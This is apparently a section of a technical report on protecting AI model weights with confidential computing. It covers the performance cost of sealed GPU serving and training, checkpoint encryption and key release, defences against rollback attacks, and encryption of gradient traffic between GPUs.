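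Replies are tiny beside the weights. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a sealed machine with eight GPUs produced about 5,700 tokens per second while handling 128 requests at once. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that comes to 23 kilobytes per second. Suppose that an attacker got malicious code into the enclave and replaced every reply with a piece of the weights:

time to leak = 2 terabytes ÷ 23 kilobytes per second ≈ 2.8 years

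If an attacker sent out the weights in place of a server's replies, customers would notice the gibberish within minutes. Hiding the data more carefully would slow the theft further. But an attacker who controlled 400 such servers could divide up the file and finish in two and a half days, so any limit on output has to apply to all the servers together.

Finally, each server works alone or in a small group. On Blackwell, NVIDIA's current generation of GPUs, one confidential virtual machine can include up to eight GPUs, and the hardware encrypts the links between them. Those links are unencrypted on the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. A provider with 400 servers can run 400 separate seals that never exchange weights or anything computed from them. Attestation typically happens once, when a server starts, and adds no time to individual requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted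 AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

Not every service fits this description. At 16 bits per weight, the example model would need at least 11 B200s, and therefore two machines. Some providers also process prompts on one group of machines and generate replies on another, which means sending the cache of intermediate results across a network. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfer between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to pass through both machines' processors. They did not measure the effect on performance.

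### What the seal costs

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, once with protection and once without. They kept the disks, model files and GPUs the same, and changed only the GPUs' confidential mode and the processor's confidential virtual machine. They restarted the machine between runs because leftovers from earlier work could distort the results. An early run without a restart showed a loss of 16% on a workload that actually lost 2%.

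| Set-up | Throughput lost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% | The GPU waits while each new token travels to the processor |
| One GPU, patched software | About 1%, 6.5% at worst | Remaining traffic with the processor |
| Four GPUs, patched, replies of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |
| Eight GPUs, patched, replies of 2,048 tokens | 2.8–3.6% | Encrypted traffic between GPUs |
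| Eight GPUs, patched, replies of 256 tokens | 14.4% | Encrypted traffic between GPUs while they process the prompt |

The losses of 30 to 40% come from software written without confidential mode in mind. Normally the GPU starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied to the CPU. In confidential mode, the copy has to finish before the GPU can continue. With 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and throughput fell by 39%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread, which let the GPU keep working and removed nearly all of the loss.

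Instructions to the GPU also travel over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each submission. vLLM, a widely used serving program, made about 185 submissions in every step of generation. In a test with a small batch of requests, these delays added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51, and throughput fell by a third. Recording a long series of instructions as a "CUDA graph" and submitting it all at once reduces the delay. In an artificial test that imitated a language model, protection made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and only 1.04 times as long with one. Calculation inside the GPU ran at almost full speed throughout.

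Most of the performance loss that remains after these repairs comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. The loss is highest while the GPUs process the prompt, which happens once per request, so a long reply spreads it over more tokens. The headline figure of 1 to 3% therefore applies to services that generate long replies. A service that processes documents and answers in a sentence or two could lose considerably more. The same machine lost 10 to 13% in training, where GPUs exchange much more data.

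NVIDIA's own test also found a small drop in throughput, between 1.0 and 7.5% across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests. The test used the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

Both sets of results come from interested parties. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, and NVIDIA sells the chips. The results agree, which is reassuring about the effect on performance, and Asad and Grunseid describe their set-up in enough detail for a competitor to repeat the tests. But they measured only performance, left out the time that attestation and start-up take, and assumed the protection works without trying to break it.

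### Services that run this way

Several companies now offer sealed serving, but most promise to protect the user's data, not the weights. Apple runs its more demanding AI features on its Private Cloud Compute service, which until 2026 used only Apple's own chips and data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple extended the service in June 2026 to Google's data centers, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors in confidential mode. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) gives Google's account of the same system and identifies the GPUs as Blackwell.

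Apple adds safeguards beyond those of the chips. It publishes the software for inspection and keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service. For parts that could leak user data, it requires attestation that rests on at least two independent vendors. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Its commitments cover only user data, though the hardware should also hide the weights from whoever operates the machines.

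OpenAI began testing a similar feature, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers in November 2026. It keeps prompts and replies encrypted outside attested hardware so that OpenAI cannot read them, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. The Canadian company Cohere similarly promises that its Model Vault keeps customers' data hidden from both Cohere and the cloud provider, according to Kerner (2026), *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.

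Running inference in a TEE does not prove that a service is trustworthy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, then disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which serves models only from TEEs.

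A seal on user data does little to protect weights from the company that owns them. OpenAI's staff may be unable to read a customer's prompt, but the company still has copies of its weights elsewhere and decides which programs may load them. To seal weights against its own insiders, a company would have to put every copy behind a key service whose policy no single employee can change. None of the announcements from Apple, OpenAI or Cohere describes doing this.

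Protecting the weights gets more attention when they leave the owner's premises. Since August 2025, Google has offered Gemini models on hardware in customers' buildings, with confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Bring Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises* describes the protection as covering the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data as well as the owner's model. This is perhaps the closest commercial counterpart to what RAND had in mind, since the weights of a leading model sit in a building that the model's owner does not control.

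In 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of confidential virtual machines on Google's public cloud that use Blackwell GPUs and are meant to protect prompts, models and data. Google has also extended confidential inference to its own AI chips with the TPU 8tx, which uses AMD processors as hosts, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

In September 2026, the company OPAQUE introduced the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets an owner attach release conditions to a model's weights, so that a customer's machine gets access only if it runs an approved serving program. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* presents it as a way for a company to keep both its records and the model on its own machines while the model's owner retains control of the weights. The mechanism is essentially the attestation and key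 release described above, in a form that different vendors could share. The standard is still at an early stage, and its public demonstration used synthetic attestation evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

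## Optimizer states, checkpoints and the copies that training makes

A program that serves the example model reads a 2-terabyte file that never changes. A cluster training the same model holds about 16 terabytes, rewrites nearly all of it at every step and regularly saves most of it to disk. Other jobs then load the saved copies on other machines, often with different code. Encrypting this much data adds little overhead. Deciding which programs may decrypt it is harder, because the code, the machines and the weights all keep changing.

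### What Adam stores for every weight

The simplest update rule, which subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, has two weaknesses. Each gradient comes from a single batch of text, so it is noisy. Gradients also differ greatly in size from one weight to another, so no single learning rate suits them all. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced an optimizer that deals with both problems by keeping two running averages for each weight:

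m = β₁ × previous m + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × previous v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new weight = old weight − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here g is the gradient, α is the learning rate, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest setting α to 0.001, β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.999. The hats mark a correction for the start of training, explained below.

The first average, m, smooths out the noise in the gradient's direction. The second, v, tracks how large the gradient usually is, and dividing m by √v cancels that scale. If a weight's gradient is 2 at every step, m and √v both settle at 2, so the weight moves by α each time. If the gradient flips between +2 and −2, √v is still 2 but m stays close to zero, so each step is only about 5% of α.

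Both averages start at zero, which distorts the first steps. After one gradient of 2, m is 0.2 and v is 0.004, and the step would be about three times too large. Adam therefore divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t is the step number. This corrects the values to 2 and 4, and the correction shrinks as t grows.

Training also needs a more precise copy of the weights. GPUs run the forward and backward passes fastest with 16-bit numbers, but Adam's steps are often too small to change a 16-bit weight. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the nearest numbers to 1 are about 0.996 and 1.008, so subtracting 0.001 from a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. A thousand such updates would have no effect, whereas in 32 bits they would bring the weight down to zero. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to keep 32-bit "master" weights, apply the updates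 to those, and round a copy to 16 bits for the next forward pass.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up what this arrangement takes:

| Held during training | Bytes per parameter | Example model | Saved in a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | No |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | No |
| Master weights, 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB | Yes |
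| Average of gradients (m), 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB | Yes |
| Average of squared gradients (v), 32-bit | 4 | 4 TB | Yes |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB | 12 TB |

The live training state is eight times the size of the file that an inference server needs, even without activations. A checkpoint can leave out the working weights, because the software can recreate them by rounding the master weights. It can also leave out the gradients, because the software recomputes them at every step.

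A thief who only wants to run the model needs 2 of the 16 terabytes. He can take the working weights, or take the master weights and round them. The optimizer's two running averages would help him continue the training, but he could probably manage without them, because every run starts with both at zero. With Kingma and Ba's settings, even the slower average mostly reflects the last few thousand steps, a small part of a run with hundreds of thousands.

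Anyone who recorded both of Adam's averages after every step, and who knew the starting weights and the learning rate, could recompute every update and add them to the starting weights to get the current ones. That would mean copying 8 terabytes per step, so stealing the weights directly is far easier. A seal around all of GPU memory would hide both the averages and the weights.

Newer methods shrink the total. Optimizers such as Lion and Muon do not keep the second average. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues keep both averages but store each in 8 bits, and they replace the 32-bit master weight with the 16-bit working weight plus an 8-bit correction. This reduces the live state from 16 bytes per parameter to 7, or to 5 if the software discards each gradient immediately after using it. They found no measurable loss of quality in their tests, which included fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters,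 but a trillion-parameter model is 125 times as large.

*M+Adam* (2026) compares several other arrangements. AdamW, which appears in the table below, is a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, so that small updates are preserved on average.

| Method | Bytes per parameter in a checkpoint | Example model |
|---|---|---|
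| Adam, everything in 32 bits | 12 | 12 TB |
| Lion, everything in 32 bits | 8 | 8 TB |
| AdamW, averages in 16 bits | 8 | 8 TB |
| M+Adam, master weights in 8 bits | 7 | 7 TB |
| AdamW, everything in 16 bits with stochastic rounding | 6 | 6 TB |
| FlashOptim's version of AdamW | 5 | 5 TB |

M+Adam stores weights in 8 bits, but it also keeps a third average, which offsets part of the saving. All these methods make checkpoints easier to store and encrypt, but every checkpoint still contains a complete set of weights.

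### How a cluster divides the state

If a cluster trained many copies of the model side by side and gave each copy its own full state, it would store the same 16 bytes per parameter over and over. Rajbhandari and colleagues remove the duplication in three stages. For a model with P parameters and N GPUs that would otherwise each hold everything, the memory per GPU is as follows:

| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Bytes per GPU | Example model on 1,024 GPUs |
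|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16P | 16 TB |
| Master weights and averages | 4P + 12P/N | About 4 TB |
| Those and the gradients | 2P + 14P/N | About 2 TB |
| Those and the working weights | 16P/N | About 16 GB |

Only the last version fits on a GPU, and it requires 50% more communication than the others. PyTorch, the most common software for training, offers it as fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP).

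Sharding saves memory, but it does not protect the weights the way splitting a secret among several people would. A GPU that stores only 1/1,024 of the model still needs all of a layer's weights to compute that layer. It collects the missing weights from the other GPUs just before each layer and discards them afterward. Every GPU therefore receives every layer during a single training step, so an intruder who controlled one GPU and had somewhere to store 2 terabytes could in principle collect the whole model in one pass.

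Large runs often divide the computation as well, so that each GPU works only on its own part of the model. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a run at ByteDance that trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs. The run spread each copy of the working weights across 128 GPUs, so an intruder would have needed access to 128 GPUs, or 16 machines with eight each, to get a complete copy. But the cluster held 70 copies, all being trained at once.

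Engineers can also bring back copies that sharding removed when they need more speed. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes the training of Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 22% when the team extended fully sharded training from 16 machines to 60. The team recovered the lost throughput with a hybrid method, which shards the model within each group of GPUs, so that every group holds a full copy.

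### How often runs save, and how much they keep

Lablup has published one of the more detailed records of checkpointing in a large run. The cluster had 63 machines, three of them spares, with eight B200 GPUs each. Over 55 days, Lablup detected 523 checkpoints. Each was about 1.3 terabytes, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, which is close to the 12 in the table above. During the main phase of pretraining, the run saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours.

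The best interval depends on how long a save takes and how often the run fails. Lablup uses a standard formula:

best interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

Saves took an estimated 18 seconds and the run failed about every 56 hours, so the formula gives a checkpoint interval of 45 minutes, a third of the one the team used. In a later phase the team shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, which brought the total time spent saving checkpoints and redoing lost work close to the theoretical minimum. The best interval is shorter when saves are faster or failures are more frequent.

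Many of these checkpoints stay in storage. Lablup's storage system grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes during the 55 days, mainly because of checkpoints. The increase would hold nearly 400 of the 523 checkpoints. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance keeps all checkpoint files so that it can trace a model's history, and moves older ones from fast drives to cheaper disks. Smaller projects keep fewer, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends keeping two.

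### Where else complete copies appear

A checkpoint passes through several places on its way to storage. In Lablup's cluster, each machine copied its share from GPU memory into a staging buffer in ordinary memory, up to about 48 gigabytes per machine, then sent it over the network. After a restart, some machines reloaded data that the operating system had kept in memory from the previous session. This saved time, but it meant that ending the training job had not cleared the data from those machines.

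Some systems keep backups in memory because memory is faster than disk. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stores recent changes both on the machine that made them and in the memory of other machines, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage in the background. After a common failure such as a GPU crash, the run can recover without reading everything back. *BitSnap* (2025) also usually reloads from copies in memory.

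Jobs other than the training run create further copies. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 34,794 times that somebody at ByteDance loaded a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that saved it. Only 1,870 of these loads resumed pretraining, while 13,080 moved a model to a different stage of training and 19,844 were for evaluation. The figures cover text, image and video models of all sizes.

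Even a small project can leave copies in many places. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes training a 2.5-billion-parameter Tamil language model on a single machine with eight GPUs. About every two hours, a program on another computer copied the newest checkpoint, roughly 33 gigabytes, off the training machine. A second program archived a copy to a local disk every 10,000 steps. During the run, the team also converted some checkpoints to a widely used format for evaluation on other machines. A frontier lab would also export weights for serving and, in reinforcement learning, frequently send them to the servers that generate answers.

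Copies can also end up in unintended places. *What Broke & Why* warns that if a network drive is not properly connected, a program can write a model to the local disk of its container (the isolated environment it runs in) and still report success. The guide treats this as a reliability problem because the next job may load an outdated checkpoint. If the weights are secret, it is also a security problem because the local copy is missing from the owner's inventory.

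### What encrypting a checkpoint costs

Encrypting each checkpoint before it left the TEE would make all of these copies much less dangerous. A forgotten drive would then hold only unreadable data, and the owner could make every copy useless by destroying the key.

The example model's 12-terabyte checkpoint comes to about 12 gigabytes per GPU on 1,024 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers at roughly 10 gigabytes per second, so each GPU can send its share to the processor in about 1.2 seconds. The processor then has to encrypt the data again under the checkpoint's own key, which can happen in the background while training continues. Asad and Grunseid put the limit for one processor core at 13.9 gigabytes per second, so this step takes nearly another second.

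The volume of data to encrypt is not an obstacle, because two seconds per save is less than 0.03% of the time when saves are 2.2 hours apart. Lablup's saves took about 18 seconds without encryption, and ByteDance took 51 seconds to save its 405-billion-parameter model, though it paused training for less than one second.

Encryption restricts how software stores checkpoints. Systems that save only what has changed must compute the differences inside the TEE before encrypting, because encryption hides what two checkpoints have in common.

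Loading a checkpoint on a different number of GPUs than saved it needs similar care. Wan and colleagues' system saves the model in pieces and records each piece's name, position and size in one index file. If six GPUs load what eight GPUs saved, each looks up the pieces it needs and reads only those bytes. An encrypted version would need blocks small enough for GPUs to fetch and verify separately. It would also need to protect the index, because an attacker who could edit it might swap one part of the model for another.

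Before this system, ByteDance ran separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result. These jobs took between 10 and 31 minutes on average and left another copy in storage.

### Which code may open a checkpoint

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, calls for checkpointing that can work around faulty hardware "without compromising the security or integrity of the workload." To meet that goal, a key service has to recognize a legitimate restart.

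The strictest approach ties the key to one program on one chip. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes TEEs on small connected devices that derive a key from the measurement of their code and the identity of the device. A training run that used such a key would soon be unable to decrypt its own checkpoints, because fixing a bug changes the measurement and replacing a broken machine changes the identity. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) discusses the problem of changing machines for Intel's early enclaves, and notes that an enclave can instead request its key from a central service such as AWS's.

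A central service can release the key to any genuine machine whose code is on an approved list. The owner must decide whether the measurement of that code should include the number of machines and how they divide the model. If it does, every change of layout needs a new approval. If it doesn't, an operator can change those settings freely, so reviewers must make sure that no unmeasured setting could, for example, redirect unencrypted output to another disk.

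The list also has to include programs other than the training program. ByteDance's figures suggest that evaluation jobs, which use different software from training, load checkpoints far more often than interrupted runs do. Programs that run later training stages or export the weights to servers need the key too. A flaw in any one of these programs could expose the weights, even if the owner has reviewed the others carefully.

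Separate keys for different parts of a checkpoint help only a little. Wan and colleagues' system already writes the model and the optimizer state to separate files, so an owner could give evaluation jobs the key to the model alone. Those jobs could not read the optimizer's averages, but they could still read the weights, which are what a thief wants.

The rule for releasing a key should depend on the kind of request. When a run crashes and the same program asks for its latest checkpoint, the key service can release the key automatically. The restart should not have to wait for a person's approval, since Lablup's cluster typically retried a failed run after 11 minutes. Requests involving new code, an older checkpoint or a new kind of job could require approval from two people. Contacting the service would add little delay to a restart, because Lablup's runs took 33 minutes on average to load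 their checkpoints and data.

### Replayed checkpoints and legitimate branches

Encryption keeps a checkpoint secret and reveals tampering, but it does not show whether the checkpoint is current. An attacker who controls the storage could replace today's file with last week's, which is equally genuine. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) calls this a rollback attack. In training, it could waste a week of computation or undo a correction the team had made to the model.

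Going back to old code with a known flaw might leak the weights, though going back to an old checkpoint does not by itself. The owner therefore has to withdraw approval from outdated programs, as in serving. In training, the withdrawal has to cover every stored checkpoint, including those from months ago. A company that keeps hundreds of checkpoints to trace a model's history then needs its current code to read all the old formats, because the original code can no longer get the key.

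The usual defense against replay is a monotonic counter, a number stored in trusted hardware that can only increase. The program includes the current number in each saved state and later rejects any state whose number does not match. Burke and colleagues point out that the first version of Intel's SGX had such counters, but the Intel and AMD technologies behind today's confidential virtual machines do not. Users of those technologies have to get a counter from an HSM, another security chip or an outside service.

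A counter on each machine would be unsafe for training, because runs move between machines. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* shows how an attacker could exploit this. A program saves a state numbered 1 and then several newer ones. The attacker keeps the first, moves the program to another machine, and waits until the new machine's counter reaches 1. The program then accepts the old state because its number matches the counter. The counter for a training run should therefore be kept in a central service that all the machines share.

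A plain counter would also block normal work. If a run becomes unstable, engineers may want to return to a checkpoint from before the instability. Researchers may also start several experiments from the same checkpoint, each with its own next step.

Burke and colleagues' system, Rebound, allows authorized rollbacks by treating each one as a new event. It adds an entry to a permanent log, stating that the current version is now a copy of an earlier one, and increases the counter as usual rather than turning it back. To retire a version, the system adds a marker that bars anyone from restoring it. An insider with the right permissions can still order a harmful rollback, but cannot hide it.

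Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on ordinary software releases, where it added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5% to complex ones. Nobody appears to have published a test on a large training run. The design seems to suit such a run, since it saves a checkpoint every hour or two and can register each one as a single entry. The design would need an addition to handle branches, perhaps a separate history for each experiment with a pointer to the checkpoint it started from.

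### Identifying weights that keep changing

An owner can identify a finished model by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. After testing the model, the owner approves the hash once, and every server can check its copy against that hash before loading it.

Checking the weights against a hash known in advance doesn't work during training, because each step changes almost every weight and nobody can know the next hash without doing the computation. The service can record the hash of a checkpoint after the training program has written it, which will expose later tampering. But a matching hash doesn't show that the weights are the ones training should have produced.

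The same weights can also have several hashes. If 1,024 GPUs save a model and 512 GPUs save it again, the files differ even though no number in the model has changed. A hash computed over the complete model in a fixed order would avoid this, but it would still change when the software rounds the weights to 16 bits or converts them for evaluation. The Agaram team checked its conversion by running both versions on the same text and comparing the scores for each possible next token. The largest difference was 0.0051, and the top choice was the same at every position. This is good evidence that the conversion was correct, but somebody has to choose how large a difference to accept.

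Some recovery methods produce a set of weights that never existed during training. *LayerCheck* (Sun, 2026) saves different layers at different times to spread out the load. After a failure, the software combines the most recent saved version of each layer, so one layer may come from step 10,000 and another from step 10,040. No hash of the whole combined model exists until the software has assembled it.

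Repeating the computation is also unreliable as a check. When Wan and colleagues resumed a run on the same arrangement of GPUs, the loss matched exactly. When they used a different arrangement, the loss continued smoothly. But GPUs that add numbers in a different order get slightly different rounding errors, which is enough to change the hash.

The practical alternative is to identify a checkpoint by its history. The training program, running in a TEE, would sign a record of the checkpoint it started from, its own measurement, the data it used, the number of steps and the hash of the result. A key service could follow these records back to the start of the run and reject any checkpoint with a gap in its history. Each record is only as trustworthy as the code that signed it, so the service also needs evidence that somebody reviewed that version of the training program.

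## Encrypting gradient traffic between thousands of chips

Gradients are harder to encrypt than checkpoints because chips exchange them at every step, whereas a run saves a checkpoint only every hour or two. A GPU cannot add its own numbers to an encrypted gradient, so it must decrypt the gradient, add to it, and encrypt the sum before passing it on. The newest GPUs do this within one machine with modest overhead. But training a frontier model takes hundreds of machines, and confidential mode has so far blocked the fastest way to send data between them.

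### An all-reduce with three chips

The usual method is the ring all-reduce, the default in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. Suppose that three GPUs have each computed a gradient of three numbers and all of them need the totals. (Real GPUs would have billions of numbers and cut them into three pieces.)

| | Piece A | Piece B | Piece C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
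| GPU 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| GPU 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Total needed | 12 | 15 | 18 |

Each GPU sends only to the next one in the ring, and GPU 3 sends to GPU 1.

1. GPU 1 sends its A to GPU 2, which adds 1 to its own 4 and gets 5. Meanwhile GPU 2 sends its B to GPU 3, which gets 13, and GPU 3 sends its C to GPU 1, which gets 12.
2. Each GPU passes on the sum it has just made. GPU 3 now completes A at 12, GPU 1 completes B at 15, and GPU 2 completes C at 18.
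3. Each GPU sends its finished total to its neighbor.
4. Each GPU forwards the total it has just received, and all three now have 12, 15 and 18.

Engineers call the first two steps scatter-reduce and the last two all-gather. With n GPUs, each phase takes n − 1 steps, and each message contains 1/n of the gradient:

data sent per GPU = 2 × (n − 1)/n × size of the gradient

With three GPUs, each sends 1.33 times the size of the gradient, and with a thousand, each sends almost exactly twice the size. Adding GPUs therefore adds little to the data each one sends, but it does increase the number of messages.

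### Where encryption enters

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, trust only what is inside the processor and GPU packages and assume that an attacker can read or change anything on the connections between them. The sender must therefore encrypt each message and compute a tag that exposes tampering, and the receiver must verify the tag and decrypt the message. In an all-reduce across n GPUs, each GPU sends one message and receives one in each of the 2(n − 1) steps, so it must encrypt or decrypt 4(n − 1) messages in total.

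A training step usually involves many all-reduces. PyTorch collects gradients in "buckets" and starts exchanging each bucket when it is full, while the backward pass continues through the remaining layers. Without encryption, this hides nearly all the communication behind computation. With k exchanges per step, the count becomes

operations per GPU per step = 4k(n − 1)

GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 142 exchanges per step. On four GPUs, that makes 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. ResNet-50, a small image-recognition model, needs five exchanges, or 60 operations.

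A GPU can encrypt many blocks of data at once, but the standard method computes the tag as a chain in which each step depends on the one before. Lee and colleagues divided each message into as many as 65,536 shorter chains so the GPU could work on them in parallel.

### What an eavesdropper could recover

How much this traffic reveals depends on how the cluster divides the model. In fully sharded training, every GPU receives all the weights at each step, so anyone who records one GPU's traffic gets nearly the whole model.

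Clusters that shard only the optimizer state are no safer. Each GPU updates its share of the weights and sends the new values to the others, so about half of the data exchanged is up-to-date weights.

If every GPU kept a full optimizer state, only gradients would cross the links between copies of the model. One gradient does not reveal the weights, but an eavesdropper who had the starting weights, the optimizer settings and every gradient since could repeat all the updates, much as with a full record of Adam's averages. For the example model, the eavesdropper would have to capture 2 terabytes per step without missing any. It would be more practical to steal a checkpoint and keep it current by applying each new gradient. Rounding differences would make the stolen copy drift from the original, but it would probably still work about as well.

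Some clusters also split individual layers across GPUs, which then exchange activations. An eavesdropper could record the inputs and outputs of each part of the model and train a copy of that part to reproduce them. This should provide much more information than distillation from a public interface, which shows only the final text.

Encryption hides the content of gradient traffic but not its timing or volume, from which an observer could estimate the number of parameters. Authentication tags let the receiving chip detect altered gradients, which an attacker could otherwise use to change what the model learns.

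The links between machines most need encryption. Their traffic passes through cables and switches, and whoever controls a switch can have it copy the traffic to another port. Tapping the same data inside a server is harder because it requires attaching equipment to high-speed connections on a circuit board.

### Encryption in software

When Lee and colleagues ran their experiments, NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs in one virtual machine, so they wrote GPU programs to do the encryption and tagging that the driver would have done. They checked this emulation against NVIDIA's real confidential mode on a single H100. Training times differed by 13% and 16% for two image models and by an average of 1.3% for language models.

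They then trained six models with and without the emulated protection. The table shows how many times longer a training step took with it.

| GPUs | ResNet-50 | Worst result | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 16.8 (GPT-2 Large) | Not given |
| 4 | 3.29 | 42.4 (GPT-2 Large) | 8.68 |
| 8 | Not given | 81.8 (GPT-2 XL) | 16 |

GPT-2 XL took 41.6 times as long on four GPUs. The mean of 8.68 is evidently geometric, because the two GPT-2 models alone would bring the arithmetic mean of the six results to 14.

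The GPT-2 figures probably overstate how much a large run would slow down. Those models used so much memory that each GPU could process only one example at a time, so it did little computation between gradient exchanges. The image models processed 1,024 images per batch and slowed down far less.

Lee and colleagues found that larger buckets recovered most of the lost time. GPT-2 XL needed 145 transfers of 44 megabytes with the default setting (their formula gives 142), but only nine transfers of 430 megabytes with the best one. Each large transfer took only 1.6 times as long to encrypt as a small one, so total encryption time fell by 90%. Even larger buckets performed worse because they exceeded what the GPU could process in parallel.

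After this change, training on four GPUs still took 3.03 times as long as without protection. The published figures are not quite consistent, because Lee and colleagues report a 7.31-fold improvement, but reducing the slowdown from 41.6-fold to 3.03-fold would be a 13.7-fold improvement. A 7.31-fold improvement would leave a slowdown of about 5.7-fold. Either slowdown would be far too expensive for a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

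Fully sharded training of GPT-2 XL on two GPUs took only 21% longer with protection. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of data in each exchange, but fully sharded training sends more data overall, so the smaller number of exchanges seems a better explanation. By their description, fully sharded training needs only five collective operations per step, which come to 10 encryptions and decryptions per GPU, compared with 568 for the ordinary method on two GPUs.

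Training took 1.81 times as long with the GPUs arranged as a tree instead of a ring, because GPUs in the middle of the tree had to encrypt and decrypt for several neighbors while the others waited.

### Encryption in the link

Asad and Grunseid's benchmark of eight B200 GPUs, whose serving results appear above, also covers training. The training runs used real encryption, performed in the hardware of NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

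| Model | Arithmetic | Step without protection | Step with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters | 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion parameters | 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | Not specified | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of its specialized parts, while a dense model uses all its weights for every token. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole performance loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs, and found that calculation and memory were unaffected. In a separate test on four GPUs, the speed of an all-reduce fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. They describe this as a 10% loss, but it is nearly 16%. Very short messages slowed down more, with the delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Confidential mode also disables a feature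 that lets NVIDIA's switch chips send one message to several GPUs at once.

The result for 8-bit arithmetic is puzzling. Asad and Grunseid suggest that encryption takes up a larger share of each training step because faster calculation shortens the step while the traffic stays the same. But in their test, 8-bit steps took longer than 16-bit steps even without protection. They recommend 16-bit arithmetic for confidential training, and their figures support this for the model and software they tested.

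These results differ so much from the slowdowns in the earlier experiment mostly because of where the encryption takes place. Lee and colleagues' programs ran on the GPU itself, which took time away from training. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Blackwell's links have their own cryptographic hardware, which runs at or near the connection's full speed.

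The tests also trained different models and divided the work differently. The dense model on Blackwell had about 27 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and spent far longer computing in each step. All eight GPUs worked on a single copy of it, so they exchanged activations but did not add up gradients from different copies. Asad and Grunseid therefore did not directly measure the gradient exchange that Lee and colleagues studied. The same links would carry those gradients, though, so the loss should be closer to 13% than to a factor of eight.

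### Why eight GPUs are not a cluster

The example model's 16 terabytes of training state would need at least 88 B200s, or 11 machines with eight each, before counting activations. A company would use many more to train the model in a reasonable time. Most of these GPUs would be in different machines, which NVLink does not connect.

Ordinary clusters use RDMA, which lets network cards read and write the memory of chips in other machines without going through the CPU. NVIDIA's version for GPUs is GPUDirect RDMA. A confidential GPU cannot allow this, because the network card is outside the TEE and would read unencrypted weights and gradients.

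In the August 2025 release notes for its confidential computing software, NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential mode. GPUDirect RDMA is not on the notes' separate list of missing features that might arrive later. Asad and Grunseid found that it was still blocked in the newer software they tested in 2026.

Each message therefore has to pass through the processors of both machines, and it is encrypted and decrypted three times. The sending GPU encrypts the data and copies it to a bounce buffer in ordinary memory. The confidential virtual machine on the processor decrypts it, encrypts it again for the other machine, and sends it to the network card. The second machine's processor decrypts it and encrypts it for its own GPU, which fetches and decrypts it.

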